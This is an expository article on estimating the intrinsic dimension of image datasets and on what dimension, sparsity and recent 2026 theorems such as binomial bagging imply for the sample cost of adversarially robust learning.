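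The two-nearest-neighbour estimator uses only the ratio T₂/T₁ of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In k dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ^(−k), so the estimator plots the logarithm of the share of points above μ against ln μ and fits a line, whose slope is −k. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, treat it as the m = 2 case of the maximum-likelihood method. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.027 in 26 and 1.005 in 150, so in high dimension the estimate depends on very small differences between the two distances.

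Both estimators assume that the density is constant out to the last neighbour they use, which is unrealistic in high dimension. The nearest-neighbour distance scales as n^(−1/k), and for n = 50,000 points this factor is still 0.66 at dimension k = 26 and 0.90 at k = 100, so a point's neighbourhood extends across much of the dataset. The edges of the data then cut off some of the more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate too low.

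### Estimates for image datasets

Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to several standard datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). These are some of their results for different numbers of neighbours m.

| Dataset | Ambient dimension | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
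| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All the estimates are far below the ambient dimension, but the CIFAR-10 figure doubles between m = 3 and m = 20. Estimates from other methods vary much more. On CIFAR-10, the two-nearest-neighbour estimator gave 11, a method based on distances along a graph of neighbours gave 7, and a variant of maximum likelihood that corrects for curvature and uneven density gave 96. Pope and colleagues set these three methods aside because they were inaccurate on a test set of generated images, although the one that gave 96 was accurate on high-dimensional cubes. Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28 for CIFAR-10 is close to 26, but it also comes from nearest-neighbour distances and would share their bias.

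### Tests on images of known dimension

Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on images whose dimension they could control. They generated the images with BigGAN, a neural network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a realistic picture, setting most of the numbers to zero and letting the rest vary. The network is built from linear maps, shifts and ReLU functions, none of which can raise the dimension of a set, so pictures made from ten free numbers have dimension at most ten. The table gives the estimates for 10,000 generated pictures of basenji dogs.

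| Free numbers | m = 3 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

With 20 neighbours, the estimate is too high for up to 16 free numbers and stops rising at about 32, so an estimate near 30 could come from a true dimension of 35 or of 100. Part of this plateau may reflect the true dimension, because the count of free numbers is only an upper bound on it and some of them may barely change the picture. Pope and colleagues avoided this doubt in a second experiment by adding 2,560-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, which made the true dimension at least 2,560. Their estimates were between 136 and 197.

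Schulte and Rügamer also found that the underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension. They show that even the order of the estimates can be wrong, although researchers often treat the estimates as lower bounds and compare only their order. The estimated dimension of the data typically rises in the early layers of a neural network and falls later. But most network layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and so cannot raise the dimension of a set. The rise must therefore come from the estimator. One possible reason is that early layers magnify small variations until these affect the distances between neighbours.

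### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model can also be used to estimate dimension. For any noisy image, the model computes a direction that leads back towards realistic images. Close to the data surface, that direction is almost perpendicular to the surface. Many such directions computed around one image span the d − k dimensions perpendicular to the surface, so k is d minus the number of dimensions they span.

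*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) used this method to estimate a dimension of 66 for the MNIST digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. The method was consistently accurate on two artificial image sets of known dimension, and on one of them no other method was. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a similar procedure and found values between 66 and 120 for the ten digits, including the same 66 for the digit 1 but 104 for the digit 9. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the earlier maximum-likelihood estimates for image datasets severe underestimates.

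The larger dimension estimates are not necessarily the right ones for robustness. A diffusion model can detect variation much finer than the distance between neighbouring training images, such as slight changes in grey level along the edge of a pen stroke. Directions in which images vary by less than the width of a covering cell add few cells. The useful dimension for a covering bound is therefore the one measured at the scale of the cells, which may lie between the two kinds of estimate.

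### Classes with different dimensions

The digits 1 and 9 differ in dimension, and so do the classes in most image datasets. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of each class separately by maximum likelihood. The estimates differed widely between classes in every dataset they tested except SVHN. They varied much less between random subsets of a single class, so the differences between classes are not sampling noise.

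A single estimate for a whole dataset can hide differences in dimension within it. Brown and colleagues generated two sets of 64,000 images with BigGAN. One had up to 120 dimensions and an estimate of 22, and the other had at most one dimension and an estimate of 3. The estimate for the two sets combined was 5, close to the 5.3 predicted by averaging the inverses of 22 and 3. But a learner that has to cover the data needs enough cells for both sets. With four cells along each axis, covering 22 dimensions takes about 18 trillion cells, compared with about a thousand for five dimensions.

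### What the estimates mean for covering

The box-counting bound for nearest neighbours requires 37 examples per occupied cell. If CIFAR-10 has dimension 26 and each cell has a side of 0.25, the number of cells is 4^26, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, and the bound is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ examples. The training set has 50,000. The measured separation between classes requires cells about 0.1 wide, which would make the bound even larger.

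At this cell size, 50,000 examples meet the bound only up to dimension 5. Even MNIST, with an estimated dimension of 13, would need about 2.5 billion examples, yet networks trained on 60,000 become robust. MNIST's near-binary pixels explain this robustness better than its low dimension does.

These counts assume that the data fill the whole range along each of the k coordinates and that the surface doesn't fold. A dimension estimate can't confirm either assumption, so low dimension neither explains why robust learning on a dataset needs few extra samples nor guarantees that it will.

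### Dimension and accuracy across datasets

Intrinsic dimension affects how many samples a network needs for standard accuracy. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish generated images of basenjis from those of beagles. The networks needed more training images to reach a given test error when the image generator had 128 free inputs than when it had 16. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the number of free inputs unchanged, barely changed the test error.

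That second result does not extend to robustness, since Haldar and colleagues found that networks became easier to attack when images had more pixels.

Estimated dimension only partly explains how hard an image dataset is to learn. MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally needed more training images the higher their estimated dimension, but some of their learning curves crossed when the training sets were small. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10 but is harder to classify, perhaps because it has ten times as many classes. Within CIFAR-100, Brown and colleagues found that classes with higher estimated dimension had lower accuracy. The correlations were between −0.24 and −0.27, so dimension accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in accuracy between classes.

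#### Vulnerability and label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, examined both dimension and vulnerability to attack. They used two-way classification tasks, one from each of four datasets of ordinary images and seven of medical scans. They trained six convolutional networks on 500 to 1,750 images per task, without adversarial training. Within each group of datasets, test loss on unperturbed images typically rose with the estimated dimension. But networks trained on medical scans did much worse than those trained on ordinary images of similar dimension.

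To explain the difference, Konz and Mazurowski introduced label sharpness. For labels of 0 and 1, it is one divided by the smallest Euclidean distance between two images with different labels in a sample of 1,000, so it is higher when the classes are closer together. It was about 2.5 times higher for medical scans, where a small tumour can change the label while the rest of the picture stays the same.

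They then attacked the networks with a single gradient step of sup-norm size between 1/255 and 8/255. Test loss rose more on datasets with sharper labels, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.77 depending on the network and attack size. With only 11 datasets, correlations below about 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance, and only about a third of the 24 reported values exceed that. Their theorem on robustness depends on label sharpness and has no term for dimension. The networks had no defence, so the experiment does not show how many examples a robust learner would need.

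Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that higher dimension tends to go with lower robustness and a need for more samples. They also note as a weakness that most studies examine one property of the data at a time, although the properties are hard to separate. Reducing the dimension, for instance, leaves fewer features to tell the classes apart and may bring the classes closer together.

### The images that a network accepts

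*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* relates dimension to robustness across networks instead of datasets. For each class, it considers the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with probability above 90%, including images that no person would recognise. It samples this set by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the class probability until it passes 90%.

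The paper measures the dimension of these samples with the two-nearest-neighbour estimator and with the participation ratio. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components. It equals 3 if three components have equal variance and the rest have none, and 1.5 if the three variances are 9, 1 and 1. It describes how evenly the data spread over directions, so it can be large even for a one-dimensional curve that bends through many of them.

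| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The figure of 20 to 24 for photographs is about twice what Pope and colleagues obtained with the same estimator on all of CIFAR-10, another sign of how uncertain these numbers are.

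The comparison covers 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Both measures fell as robust accuracy rose, but the paper shows this only in plots and gives no correlation coefficient. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were still growing at a million samples, so they are lower bounds, although the order of the networks was the same at every sample size. The participation ratio also fell as robust accuracy rose among ImageNet networks with at least 70% standard accuracy.

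#### What the correlation can show

Strictly speaking, all these sets have the same dimension. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if one image scores above 90%, every valid image close enough to it does too, and the set contains a small 3,072-dimensional region. The measured differences between networks therefore describe how the samples spread out.

The way the samples are generated also links them to robustness. A tiny change to noise is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure noise, whose participation ratio is close to 3,072. A robust network requires larger changes, which may push different samples in similar directions. The measured dimension would then partly reflect how far the search had to move the image, which is a form of robustness. An experiment with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image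 matches a text, fits this explanation. The images it matched to a string of random letters had about the same dimension as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

The paper partly addresses this concern by starting the search from photographs instead of noise. For the truck class, distances to the accepted set from the two starting points were strongly correlated. This check does not show whether the dimension would be the same.

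To explain why dimension should matter, the paper models the accepted set as an ellipsoid with s dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point in the pixel cube to the ellipsoid is about

(3,072 − s)/6 + max(0, √(s/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The squared distance falls from about 500 for small s to about 50 when s is 3,072. In Euclidean length, that is a fall from 22 to 7. But the usual attack of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid lies about four times too far away for the attack to reach it from a typical point. High dimension brings the set closer in this model, but it does not by itself produce adversarial examples of the usual size.

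One result in the study suggests that the measure relates to what people see. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the accepted images of deer, dogs and horses were recognisable and had participation ratios of 80 to 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000, and every sample looked like noise. The training method and the data both affect these sets of accepted images, so we can't infer from their dimension how many examples robust learning requires.

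### How sparse images are

Dimension counts the ways in which images can vary, while sparsity concerns how many coordinates each image uses. MNIST is sparse in pixels, since a typical digit has about 150 non-zero pixels out of 784. But different digits use different pixels, so the inputs are sparse and the weights are dense. In this case, an encoder that sets small values to zero can help.

As a rough illustration, suppose a linear classifier gives all 784 pixels weights of size 1/28, and a digit has 150 white pixels that all favour the correct label, with every other pixel black. The score is 5.4. A sup-norm attack of size 0.3 can lower it by 8.4, mostly by brightening black pixels. If the classifier first sets every pixel below 0.35 to zero, the attack can change only the white pixels and lowers the score by 1.6. Real digits have grey pixels at the edges of strokes, which may fall close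 to the threshold.

Colour photographs are not sparse in pixels. Because an animal can appear anywhere in the frame, their labels also don't depend on a small fixed set of pixels, which sparse weights on pixels would require.

Photographs are much closer to sparse in terms of wavelets. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the power of CIFAR-10 images at each spatial frequency f with the 1/f² law that natural images typically follow. Under this law, the patterns within each doubling of size account for about the same share of the variance. The next table uses the law, with a pixel standard deviation of a quarter, to estimate wavelet coefficients for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. These estimates do not come from the paper.

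| Haar pattern size in pixels | Number of coefficients | Typical size | Largest change under an 8/255 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 768 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 4 × 4 | 192 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 8 | 48 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| 32 × 32 | 3 | 2.07 | 1.00 |

The 15 coefficients in the last two rows carry about 40% of the variance, so a few numbers describe much of the picture. But at every scale, a typical coefficient is only about twice as large as the change an attacker can make to it. If an encoder sets its threshold equal to that change, which is the lowest safe value, the attacker can switch on or off any coefficient smaller than twice the change. If the coefficients followed a Gaussian distribution, about two-thirds of them would be in that range.

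Real wavelet coefficients are more uneven than Gaussian ones, with most close to zero and a few, at the edges of objects, large. The power spectrum does not show this because it contains only averages. Uneven coefficients make a higher threshold more attractive. Suppose they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the threshold is three times the largest change an attacker can make to a coefficient. About 19% of the coefficients are then close enough to the threshold for the attacker to move them across it, while the encoder keeps only 13%. The attacker cannot change all the vulnerable coefficients by the maximum at once, but the encoder's output is still far from stable.

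Learned dictionaries can describe images with even fewer active patterns. Pope and colleagues mention studies of small image patches that support the view that natural images are very sparse, which motivated early work on sparse codes. Principal components are a simple learned dictionary, but every image uses the same few hundred of them, so their success on CIFAR-10 is evidence of low dimension. In a sparse code, different images use different patterns, and the dictionary often contains more patterns than there are pixels. The patterns then can't all be perpendicular, so the guarantee for perpendicular patterns doesn't apply, and a dictionary that makes images sparser can also make their codes easier to disturb.

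## Over all distributions, robustness has no extra worst-case cost

It is uncertain which structures real images have, so it helps to know what a learner can guarantee without assuming any. In distribution-free learning, the learner fixes a class of classifiers in advance, such as all linear classifiers, and tries to do nearly as well as the best member of the class, whatever the distribution. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension of the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more.

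In this section, v is the VC dimension, ε is the target error instead of the attack size, and d is still the number of input coordinates.

### What the theorem guarantees

The learner knows each input's set of allowed perturbations, which can be a sup-norm ball, a list of rotated copies of an image, or anything else. If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, then on the order of v/ε examples are enough to reach a robust error of ε with high probability. Otherwise, on the order of v/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the lowest robust error in the class. Neither bound depends on the perturbation sets.

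A single bound covers both cases. If R is the lowest robust error in the class, then after n examples the learner's robust error exceeds R by at most a constant times

√(R·v/n) + v/n,

plus similar terms that account for unlucky samples. Take n = 100v and ignore the constant. The excess is at most 1% if R is zero, 2% if R is 1%, and 6% if R is 25%.

No learner can beat these rates for every perturbation set, because if the only allowed perturbation of x is x itself, robust learning is ordinary learning, and the known lower bounds for ordinary learning have the same form.

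Montasser obtained the v/ε rate slightly earlier, in August 2026, with a related algorithm and a different proof. His bound for classes without a perfect member has an extra logarithmic factor, which is about 11 for 50,000 examples. He also determined how many rounds of robust training such a learner needs.

### Why learners confined to the class can fail

The natural method is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation works for every class of finite VC dimension. But Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every learner that must return a member of the class, including robust empirical risk minimisation, fails however many examples it has.

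A simplified version of their construction makes any such learner fail when given m examples. It places 3m points so far apart that their perturbation balls do not overlap, and labels them all +1. For each set of m of these points, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single spot inside each of the m balls and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a spot. The VC dimension is at most 1 because two spots of the same classifier always get equal labels, and two spots of different classifiers never both get −1.

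Now let the data be uniform over 2m of the points. The classifier whose bad spots all lie in the other m balls has zero robust error. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the 2m points, and it has to return a classifier with m bad spots. It can avoid the balls it has seen, but at least half of the remaining balls belong to data points. If the 2m points are chosen at random, its expected robust error is therefore at least 25%.

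A majority vote of any three different members of this class outputs +1 everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. The vote is perfectly robust, but it is not in the class.

#### When training within the class is enough

Some classes avoid this failure. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proved that for a finite set of N classifiers that includes a perfect one, robust empirical risk minimisation needs on the order of log N/ε examples. In the construction above, log N is about 1.9m, so m examples are too few for this guarantee. Linear classifiers under the usual attacks also avoid the failure, by the result of Cullina and colleagues.

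Montasser cites an earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour for the case where each input has at most k perturbations. For training within the class, the bound is of order v·log k/ε, up to further logarithms. Digital images have finitely many perturbations, but k can be huge. If each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 8 steps, k can reach 17^3,072, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700.

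Restricting only the class does not remove the problem. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) proved a similar failure for classes that satisfy a naturalness condition, but it used artificial perturbation sets, which it describes as unlikely to occur in practice.

#### The exponential factor

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues also gave a learner that succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension by returning a vote. Its sample bound was of order v·v*/ε, up to logarithms, where v* is the dual VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input. It can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, so for v = 10 the bound could be of order 20,000/ε, compared with 10/ε for ordinary learning. The 2026 theorems remove the factor v*.

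The new bound also improves on bounds for an easier goal, tolerant robust learning, in which the learner faces perturbations of size r but only has to match the best classifier against slightly larger ones, of size (1 + γ)r. According to Montasser, the best earlier bound contained the factor d·log(1 + 1/γ), which is about 7,400 for d = 3,072 and γ = 0.1. The new bound needs no tolerance and depends on d only through v.

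### A vote over random halves

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. Bagging is the standard technique of training many classifiers on random resamples of the data and letting them vote. Their version works as follows:

1. Keep each training example with probability one half, independently of the others.
2. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on the examples that remain.
3. Do this for every possible subset of the training set, and classify each input by majority vote.

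There are 2ⁿ subsets, so the exact version is infeasible. A random sample of subsets gives a good approximation, and the number required is of order v* plus a logarithmic term. The training runs are independent and can be done in parallel.

Voting helps because the adversary has to commit to one perturbation, which must fool at least half of the classifiers instead of just one. Suppose one perturbation per input is fixed before training. A robustly trained classifier makes no errors on the perturbed versions of its training examples, so by ordinary learning theory it rarely errs on the perturbed versions of new ones. Few classifiers are therefore fooled by the same perturbation of a typical input. Montasser builds his proof on this observation, while Hanneke and Shaeiri count subsets directly.

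### The leave-one-out proof

Suppose some member of the class makes no robust errors on a sample of n examples. Remove one example, run the vote on the remaining n − 1, and check whether an adversary can fool it on the removed example. Repeat this for every example, and let q be the number of times the adversary succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60v. Since the removed example has the same distribution as a fresh one, the expected robust error after n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n.

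For each of the q examples, fix one perturbation on which the vote errs, called its witness.

#### Many subsets make many errors

Half of all subsets leave out a given example. The vote over these subsets is wrong at the example's witness, so at least half of them, or at least a quarter of all subsets, produce a classifier that errs there. Averaged over all subsets, the classifier therefore errs on at least q/4 witnesses.

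No classifier can err on more than q witnesses. If the classifier errs on at least q/5 witnesses for a fraction g of the subsets, the average number of errors is therefore at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. This is at least q/4 only if g is at least 1/16.

#### A given set of errors comes from few subsets

By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number M of error patterns that a class of VC dimension v can produce on q witnesses is at most (eq/v)^v when q ≥ v, where e ≈ 2.718. At least a sixteenth of all subsets produce patterns with at least q/5 errors, so some such pattern must come from at least a fraction 1/(16M) of all subsets.

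But a classifier trained on a subset is right on every perturbation of every example in that subset. A subset can produce the pattern only if it leaves out every example whose witness the pattern gets wrong. There are at least q/5 of these, and a random subset leaves them all out with probability at most 2^(−q/5). Together, the two fractions give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16M ≤ 16(eq/v)^v.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so q cannot be large. For example, a class of VC dimension 1 has at most q + 1 patterns on q witnesses. If q were 60, the left side would be 4,096 but 16M would be at most 976, a contradiction.

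#### From expected error to the full theorem

The leave-one-out bound controls only the expected error. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one voting predictor on the first n/4 examples, another on the first n/4 + 1, and so on, and take a majority vote over these predictors.

If no member of the class is perfect, a simple majority is too crude because it ignores how close each vote was. The learner instead averages the shares of positive votes, using stretches of the data between a third and two-thirds of the sample. It uses the last third to choose the threshold for a positive answer, and it does not require v or R as input.

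### How many rounds of robust training

In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three classifiers trained on separate samples achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proved that robust learning can need far more training runs when the learner can access the class only through robust empirical risk minimisation. For every v, there are classes of VC dimension v on which any such learner needs at least v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, which is 2,047 for v = 10 and about two million for v = 20. With fewer runs, its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has.

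This is because, with fewer than v* classifiers, there are always two inputs with opposite correct labels that each classifier labels the same way, so no way of combining the classifiers' answers can tell the inputs apart. Order v* runs are also enough. For linear classifiers, v* is of the same order as v, so the overhead is much smaller.

### How this fits with the gaps on particular distributions

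Both 2026 results can seem to conflict with the gaps in earlier sections. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues concerns particular distributions, while their own theory concerns the worst case. The fuller explanation below is an inference that none of these papers states.

For a given class, the theorem makes the largest number of examples that robust learning can require, over all distributions, about equal to the largest number that ordinary learning can require. Both are of order v/ε when the class has a perfect member. On a smaller family of distributions, ordinary learning may need far fewer, say s. The theorem still allows robust learning to need up to about v/ε, so the gap on that family can be as large as v/(εs), ignoring constants. A large gap therefore requires data on which ordinary learning does much better than its worst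 case. (The comparison needs a family because, for one fixed distribution, a learner that always returns the right classifier needs no data.)

The table applies this to three earlier examples, with a target error of 1%. The Gaussian entries are orders of magnitude for a fixed attack size, and the last column ignores constants.

| Data | Class with a robust member | VC dimension | Examples, standard | Examples, robust | v/ε |
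|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians, d = 10,000 | Linear, through the origin | 10,000 | 1 | about 100 | 1 million |
| Just-separable data with unknown signs, d = 3,072 | Linear | 3,073 | 1 | at least 12,000 | 307,000 |
| Random rule on 22 bits plus a tiny coordinate | All rules on the 22 rounded bits | 4,194,304 | 13 | 16.4 million | 419 million |

In the Gaussian model, robust learning also needs fewer samples than in its worst case. The number grows like √d, up to a logarithm, while the VC dimension is d. Robust learning still needs more samples than ordinary learning because ordinary learning improves on its worst case by even more. The averaging rule suits two symmetric Gaussian classes, and its guarantee on these data is much stronger than the general one.

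Just-separable linear data are closer to the pattern in which ordinary learning beats its worst case and robust learning does not. The robust lower bound of order d/n is also the worst-case rate for linear classifiers. Ordinary learning beats that rate here because the margin is large, but it too needs d/ε examples on other distributions, where the margin is small.

In the hypercube construction of Prach and Lampert, the robust and ordinary learners also use different classes. A robust learner needs the class of all rules φ on the 22 rounded bits, but an ordinary learner can use a much smaller class that contains only the sign of each single coordinate and its opposite. This class has 46 classifiers and a VC dimension of at most 5. The theorem also covers the small class, but it guarantees only that few examples are enough for a robust error close to the lowest in the class. For nearly every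 φ, that lowest error is about one half, which is no better than guessing.

Robust learning on the hypercube takes about 4v samples, where v is the VC dimension. This is well below v/ε. The factor 1/ε appears when hard examples are rare, but in this construction all patterns are equally likely.

#### When robustness makes learning easier

The theorem gives an upper limit for all perturbation sets, but learning can take far fewer examples for particular sets. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give the example of an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Only a constant classifier can then have zero robust error, so one example is enough to find it, even if the class contains every possible classifier and has infinite VC dimension. In another example, inputs have infinitely many coordinates and the adversary can change all but d of them. Linear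 classifiers also have infinite VC dimension there, but a learner that ignores the corrupted coordinates needs only on the order of d examples.

A dimension that depends on both the class and the perturbation sets determines the number of examples needed for robust learning, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser proved in 2026 that this dimension is at most a constant times the VC dimension, which settled a conjecture from the paper that introduced the new dimension.

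Votes over robustly trained classifiers do not always reach the lower number. Suppose each column of a grid has a positive point at the top, a negative point at the bottom, and a midpoint that the adversary can reach from exactly one of them. A learner that knows every perturbation set can label all midpoints correctly without any data. A learner that uses only the perturbation sets of its training examples must guess in every column it has not seen. Montasser and colleagues prove that for any sample size, such a learner can have an expected robust error of at least 1/6. Binomial bagging is a learner of this kind, but its guarantee does not apply here because the class contains every labelling of the midpoints and so has infinite VC dimension.

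### Limits of the guarantee

The vote is usually not a member of the class, so it can lack properties that the class was meant to ensure. For example, a vote over linear classifiers is a two-layer network, and running a vote over large networks takes as much computation as running every network in it. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that for some classes a learner can replace the vote with a member that agrees with it wherever the majority is large enough. This increases the number of examples by a factor that depends on how large the majority has to be.

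The proofs also assume exact robust training. In the case with a perfect member, the counting argument works only if each classifier is correct on every allowed perturbation of every example in its subset. Adversarial training of a neural network only approximates exact robust training, because it may not find the worst perturbation or the best weights.

The guarantee also holds only for the usual definition of robust error, since the exact-in-the-ball definition allows no distribution-free guarantee of this kind.

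The bound 60v/n gives weak guarantees for image datasets. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it guarantees an expected robust error of at most 10% only for classes with a VC dimension of 83 or less. Linear classifiers on these images have a VC dimension of 3,073, and the networks in use have millions of weights and generally a far larger VC dimension. The bound also requires that some classifier in the class have zero robust error.

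Neither 2026 paper tests its method on neural networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote over adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random part of the data, would reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, further adversarial training lowers the training loss but reduces robust accuracy on new images.
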